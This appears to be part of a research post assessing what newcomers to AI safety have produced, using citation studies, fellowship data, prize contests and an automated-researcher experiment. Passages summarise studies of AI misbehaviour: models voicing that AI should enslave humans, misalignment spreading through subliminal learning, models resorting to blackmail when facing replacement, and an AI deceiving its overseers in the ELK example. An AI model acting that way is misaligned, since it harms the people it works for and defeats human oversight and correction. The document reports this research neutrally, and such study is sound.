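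A field's growth may also make it harder for new ideas to get attention. Johan Chu and James Evans studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects for *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021). In years when a field published more papers, already well-known papers got a disproportionate share of citations, and the list of most cited papers changed less. New papers were also less likely to be disruptive. Chu and Evans think that readers who face too many papers rely on the well-known ones, so a promising new idea never gains an audience.

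The disruption result may come partly from how the score is calculated, since heavily cited references push a paper's score towards zero. The citation findings don't have this problem.

AI safety is small compared with the crowded fields in that study, so its newcomers should find it easier to get noticed than newcomers to a field like electrical engineering. But AI safety papers also compete for attention within machine learning, which is enormous. If safety research keeps growing at its recent pace, it will become crowded too.

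### Students, engineers and senior academics

The earlier evidence applies differently to the main groups entering AI safety. Students are mostly beginners, whose papers tend to be slightly more disruptive but less cited. But in a fellowship where mentors propose the projects, the ideas may not be the students' own. Such programmes do pair young authors with experienced ones, and in biomedicine that combination was especially likely to try out new ideas.

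A machine-learning engineer who moves into safety usually hasn't moved far from her old field. She will probably cite many of the same sources as before, so her pivot size and the expected penalty should both be small. The Soviet mathematics study found that specialists gained when a field sped up. In AI safety, the fastest-moving part may be the AI models themselves, so the engineer rather than the veteran safety researcher could be the specialist. But she mostly brings knowledge that her new colleagues already have, and the 75% who suggest the same first idea are people like her.

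Senior academics from other disciplines face the largest pivot penalty because they move furthest, but they are also the most likely to bring something different. A psychologist and an economist will probably start with different mistakes about AI, which is when Page's identity favours adding them. Many also have secure jobs, so a failed project is less of a risk to them. Questions sorted by discipline, like those of the Alignment Project, may reduce the penalty by letting them use methods they have already mastered. Working with people who know the field should also reduce it, judging by the study of inventors who entered new fields.

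One senior academic who replied to johnswentworth recommended inviting people like himself to small workshops with alignment experts, then recruiting those who engaged well. He admitted the proposal was self-serving, since he wanted such an invitation. Workshops would still be a cheap way to try out people who are unlikely to apply for a fellowship.

### Work that citation databases miss

It will be hard to tell which of these groups does best, because many AI safety researchers publish in places that citation databases cover poorly. Transformer reports that researchers often post papers on arXiv without waiting for a journal, and that some publish mainly, or at least at first, on the forum LessWrong. Databases include many preprints but very few forum posts.

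This makes it hard even to identify the newcomers. A person who has written about alignment on a forum for five years will look like a beginner when her first paper comes out, and so will an engineer with a decade of unpublished work at an AI company. If the forum writer used a pseudonym, software that matches authors by name can't connect her posts to her paper.

Missing posts can also distort disruption scores. Suppose a newcomer develops an idea from a forum discussion into a paper, and twenty later papers cite both the paper and the original post. The paper hasn't displaced its source, because all twenty still cite the post. But if the database has no record of the post, and those papers cite nothing else on the newcomer's reference list, all twenty will count as citing her paper without its sources. If nobody else cites the recorded references, her paper will get a perfect disruption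 score of 1. The post's author, who may also have been a newcomer, will get no citations in the database.

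## What newcomers to AI safety have produced so far

Citation databases miss much of the work on AI safety, so the best records of what newcomers have produced come from the programmes that train them. These programmes know who took part and when, but they also use their figures to attract applicants and donors, so they have a reason to present those figures favourably.

### MATS

The mentoring programme MATS began in the winter of 2021–22. MATS credits its fellows with more than 215 publications in the past four years, with over 17,000 citations in total. Their h-index is 59, meaning that 59 of the publications have at least 59 citations each. The average is about 79 citations per publication, but nearly three-quarters have 59 or fewer.

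MATS counts 631 alumni in the call for its winter 2027 programme. It reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, and that 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. A few months earlier, it had counted 527 alumni, just over 200 publications and 12,300 citations. Between the two counts, citations grew by about 38% and publications by about 7%, so most of the new citations probably went to papers published before the earlier count.

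Places at MATS have become much harder to get. The programme accepted about a third of applicants in summer 2022. In summer 2026 it made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants, or 5.7%, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application data. Three cohorts earlier, 878 people had applied.

The selection process puts some field-changers at a disadvantage. For the track on experimental research, which most people applied to, a language model graded applicants and MATS combined the grades as

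$$\text{score} = 0.50\,mR + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,S$$

where $R$ stands for research skills, $T$ for technical skills and $S$ for soft skills. The multiplier $m$ is 1 if the applicant's experience directly matches the projects on offer, 0.85 if it comes from a neighbouring area and 0.6 if it comes from a distant one. Someone with 80 for everything would score 80 with direct experience, 74 with neighbouring experience and 64 with distant experience.

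Time spent in AI safety itself mattered less. Among the 1,235 applicants who said how long they had been involved in the field, a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked had about a 60% chance of having been involved longer than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked. If there were no relationship, the chance would be 50%. In *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* (2026), a fellow describes getting a place with OpenAI's safety team despite having no machine-learning or AI safety experience on their CV.

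The same unsigned analysis tracks what fellows published afterwards. Combining the two parts of each cohort gives:

| Cohort | Fellows | Share with at least one publication | Average citations per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51 | 65% | 44 |
| 6 | 75 | 76% | 35 |
| 7 | 73 | 77% | 16 |
| 8 | 96 | 59% | 7 |
| 9 | 87 | 14% | 2 |

The decline in the later cohorts is mostly due to fellows having had less time to publish. Cohort 9 had had about six months, compared with about two years for cohort 6. Excluding cohort 9, 69% of fellows had published something, though the typical fellow had only one or two papers.

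Fellows who already had good publication records were more likely to publish afterwards. In cohorts 8 and 9, a reviewer's score for an applicant's earlier publications was the strongest single predictor of later ones. This is some evidence that research experience helps, even among people who are mostly new to AI safety, but the samples are small and the predictions were tested on the same fellows they were based on.

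Mentors' opinions of fellows are harder to predict. Information from the applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. A timed coding test predicted who got in, but not how mentors rated them. Coding ability could still be important, because nearly all fellows have passed a demanding selection, and small differences between good programmers may not matter much.

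In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who responded, 46% of the total, 68% had published alignment research. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the others had published, to 85%, if all of them had. It is probably below 68%, because alumni who had published were probably more willing to respond.

A later survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them. The most common answer, from 32 people, was that it had improved their research or technical skills. Thirty mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Alumni's later jobs are therefore an imperfect measure of how good their research is, since MATS can help someone get a job without making them a better researcher.

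### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's programme is newer and more closely linked to one employer. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. According to Anthropic, over 65% have published work from their fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts have joined the company full time. When Anthropic announced the programme, it hoped that every fellow would produce a paper as first or joint first author. The company's figures don't include the number of applicants, so it isn't clear how selective the programme is.

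Some of the fellows' work has had practical uses that citation counts don't measure. One fellow developed a method that needs only a handful of examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse). Anthropic calls this method a key component of the safeguards it applied to some of its more capable models. Others found flaws in blockchain contracts that attackers could have used to steal $4.6 million, and discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

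Fellows also helped to create Petri, an open-source tool that puts a model through simulated conversations to see whether it misbehaves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Petri in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* to check whether their methods worked outside the benchmarks they had optimised for. Their AI agents also drew on another piece of newcomers' work, a 2024 MATS paper by Andy Arditi and colleagues, which found that a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its internal activity.

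### Selection and mentoring

It is hard to tell how much of this work depended on the fellows being new. Both programmes choose a few people from a large pool, and many of those chosen would have done well anyway. Fellows also work with established researchers, who often supply the initial idea and help write the paper.

Suppose a mentor's papers usually collect 100 citations each. If ten fellows each write one paper with her, the programme can report 1,000 citations even if the fellows had no effect on how many each paper received. But the mentor may have more good ideas than time, in which case none of the ten papers would exist without the fellows.

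MATS could learn something about its effect by comparing its summer 2026 fellows with those who stayed on that summer's 63-person waiting list. Mentors had ranked the people on the list, so they are much more similar to the fellows than other unsuccessful applicants are. If the fellows later published far more, the programme would deserve some of the credit. However, mentors presumably put their favourites first, so part of the gap would reflect ability.

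This comparison would show whether MATS helps newcomers, but not whether newcomers do better research than other people. Testing that would require comparing fellows who had the same mentor in the same cohort but different amounts of earlier AI safety experience, so that the mentor's reputation and taste in projects would be similar for all of them. MATS appears to have the data, since it asks applicants about their experience and tracks their publications, but the published analysis doesn't compare fellows in this way.

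### Looking for new research directions

Programmes in which mentors suggest the projects are a poor test of whether newcomers bring new ideas. In 2022, Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, ran an incubator called Refine to try to draw out such ideas. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argued that the field had far too few approaches to conceptual research, the work of figuring out what solving alignment would involve. The little mentoring available focused on a few existing approaches. Conjecture wanted Refine to produce researchers with their own "radically different agendas".

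Refine ran for one cohort. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, organiser Adam Shimi wrote that he did not consider it much of a success by his main test, which was whether it had led to genuinely new directions. There were no plans for another cohort, because aiming fully at the original goal would have taken more effort and he thought MATS was already doing a great job of expanding conceptual research.

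Finding a new research direction was a demanding test for a programme as small and short as Refine. If one participant in fifty finds a new direction, a group of five has only a 10% chance of producing one, and a group would need 35 participants to have an even chance. Variations on existing approaches are more likely, and can also be useful. Refine therefore doesn't show that newcomers lack original ideas, but it doesn't support the hope that they will readily produce new research agendas if established researchers leave them alone.

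PIBBSS, another programme from 2022, instead recruits people with expertise in other subjects, such as neuroscience and physics. Its best-known result is a 2024 paper by Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, Paul Riechers, a physicist, and others. Riechers had worked for years on computational mechanics, a theory of how to predict a process whose underlying state is hidden.

Shai, Riechers and their co-authors applied this theory to a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They first trained a small one to predict sequences from a simple process with three hidden states. An ideal observer would track the probability that the process was in each state. For some processes, plotting the possible combinations of these probabilities produces a fractal. The researchers found the same fractal in the network's internal activity, which suggests that it had learned to track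 the hidden states even though its only task was to predict the next symbol.

Shai and Riechers were new to AI safety but not to research, and Riechers already knew the mathematics they used. Like Delbrück's work with Luria, the paper shows how field-changers can contribute by finding a problem that suits their existing methods. But one successful paper isn't enough to estimate how often PIBBSS fellows succeed.

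The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is trying something similar on a larger scale. It has not run long enough to show whether people from other disciplines do better work, but it could eventually provide much better evidence than Refine or a single paper, particularly if the organisers also follow a sample of rejected applicants.

### Two open prizes

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered prizes for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. For example, an AI guarding a diamond might know that a thief has stolen the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Anyone watching the camera feed would think the diamond was safe, so training the AI to give answers people approve of might teach it to say the diamond is safe.

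The prize was open to anyone. The organisers judged each proposal by looking for a counterexample, a situation in which the proposed training would produce an AI that gave false answers. This is a stricter test than asking reviewers whether they like an idea. However, a wrong proposal could still pass if the organisers failed to think of a counterexample.

The organisers received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, so about 28% of the proposals won something. Some proposals contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to the organisers, but most explored approaches the organisers had already considered, and the proposals were more similar to one another than they had expected. Later that year, John Wentworth made much the same observation about newcomers to alignment in general.

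The organisers didn't publish success rates by experience, so the contest can't show whether newcomers did better than people already working on alignment. Samuel Marks, who won one of the largest prizes, was then a doctoral student in mathematics at Harvard. He later moved into AI safety, and Anthropic now lists him as a mentor to its fellows. None of the proposals solved the problem, and Chen and colleagues still used the problem in 2026 as an example of research in which progress is hard to measure.

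The AI Alignment Awards followed, announcing winners in 2023. Entrants could write about goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system behaves well in training but pursues the wrong goal in new situations, or about the shutdown problem of how to design a useful AI system that doesn't resist being switched off. The winners included Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford.

Thornley suggested training AI systems to have no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later. Such a system could still prefer one outcome to another when both involved the same shutdown time, so it could be useful without having a reason to delay its shutdown. The proposal draws on philosophers' work on incomplete preferences, in which a person may not prefer either of two options without regarding them as exactly equal in value. (Someone undecided between two careers may still be undecided if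 one of them offers slightly more money.)

In 2024, Thornley and several co-authors tested the idea on simple agents that moved around a small grid collecting coins. The agents learned to choose at random between longer and shorter episodes while still collecting coins effectively within each. These agents are very different from advanced AI systems, so the experiment mainly shows that the idea can be implemented. Thornley was an experienced philosopher before moving into AI safety, so this is not an example of work by a beginner in research.

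Both prizes drew good work from people at the edge of the field, though the clearest lasting benefit of the first may have been that it brought Marks into AI safety. That could be a reason for a funder to run a contest even if few of the winning ideas last.

### Who wrote some of the influential papers of 2025

Several well-known AI safety papers from 2025 had first authors who were fairly new to the field. In February, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported what they called emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then misbehaved on unrelated subjects, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humans. It misbehaved in about 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions, while the original model almost never did.

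Training on the same flawed code did not have this effect when the user had requested it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seemed to matter more than the code itself. The result was new to many specialists as well as to the public. Within months, researchers at OpenAI had reproduced it and looked for the cause inside their models.

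In July, Alex Cloud, Minh Le, Evans and others published work on subliminal learning. They told one model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to like owls too, although the numbers had no visible connection to owls. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship supported the work, misalignment can spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data. The effect appears only if the two models started from the same base model.

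Fellows also worked on agentic misalignment. Aengus Lynch and others placed 16 leading models in simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or had a goal that conflicted with the company's.

| Paper | Lead author's earlier work on AI safety | Senior researcher's earlier work on AI safety |
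|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Betley had published on it since 2024 | Evans had published on it for about ten years |
| Subliminal learning | Cloud had published on it since 2024 | Evans, as above |
| Agentic misalignment | Lynch had published on it since 2023 | Evan Hubinger had published on it since 2019 |

(These dates come from publications, so they may understate how long people had been working on the subject.)

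All three papers paired a relative newcomer with a much more experienced researcher. Packalen and Bhattacharya found that similar pairs were good at trying out new ideas in biomedicine. But this pairing is usual in machine learning, so papers that nobody cited will often have it too.

If 90% of AI safety papers had a lead author with less than three years in the field, and experience made no difference, three influential papers chosen at random would all have such an author $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the time. The three papers are also not independent, since Evans was a senior author on two of them and Betley worked on those two as well.

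No published study appears to have compared newcomers' papers in AI safety, including the unsuccessful ones, with those of established researchers. Such a study would need to collect the field's papers and important forum posts, find out when each author began working on AI safety, and compare citations for work from the same year on similar topics. Conference organisers could help by asking authors about their experience when they submit papers, which would also provide data on rejected papers.

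### Experienced researchers and automated ones

Chen and colleagues ran a rare test of experienced AI safety researchers' ideas, but compared them with ideas from AI systems rather than from newcomers. They chose ten known alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (going along with whatever a user believes), and asked AI agents to find training methods that would correct each failure in a small model. The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and saw the score. They could repeat this process for up to 48 hours.

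For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures, which makes them fairly experienced by the field's standards.

Chen and colleagues scored each method on several benchmarks. For each benchmark they calculated

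$$c = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. If a model's score rose from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, the method would have achieved half of the possible improvement. They then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which is zero if any one of them shows no improvement. A method that achieved 60% on one benchmark, 50% on another and nothing on a third would therefore score zero overall. Methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities also failed.

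Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after about six hours on average. On deception, the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement, and the human researchers achieved 20%. On three failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities.

The contest favoured the agents, however, because only they could see their results and try again. An agent could fix a method that failed on one benchmark, but a human idea with the same fault kept its score of zero. The agents also had many more attempts, with about 150 scored methods for each failure compared with about four human ideas. Even if all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above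 the average, and the best of four only about 1. Chen and colleagues recognise both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own starting point in another 30. The two groups reached similar scores, so a direction from an experienced researcher didn't help here, at least for agents that had already read the relevant literature. But the agents relied heavily on that literature, much of which established researchers had written. On sycophancy, for instance, 98% of the agents' methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper.

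The human researchers' ideas were also no more novel than the agents'. An AI judge gave the winning automated methods novelty scores of 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. When Chen and colleagues made the agents discard unoriginal proposals, the winners' scores rose to 64 and 66. In Petri's simulated conversations, the more novel method worked much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. An AI judge's opinion is a questionable measure of novelty, and two behaviors are too few to show whether pursuing novelty usually improves results.

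The main results don't compare more and less experienced researchers, and four ideas per failure would be too few for a reliable comparison. The task also resembles an InnoCentive problem, because someone had already defined what counted as success. Experience may matter more when researchers must decide which failures to worry about, or how to measure one that has no benchmark yet.

A future study could use the same set-up to compare newcomers directly with established researchers. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so paying a second group of 28 people with no background in AI safety at the same rate would cost at most $33,600. Both groups could see their scores and revise their ideas, and nobody's reputation would affect the benchmark results.
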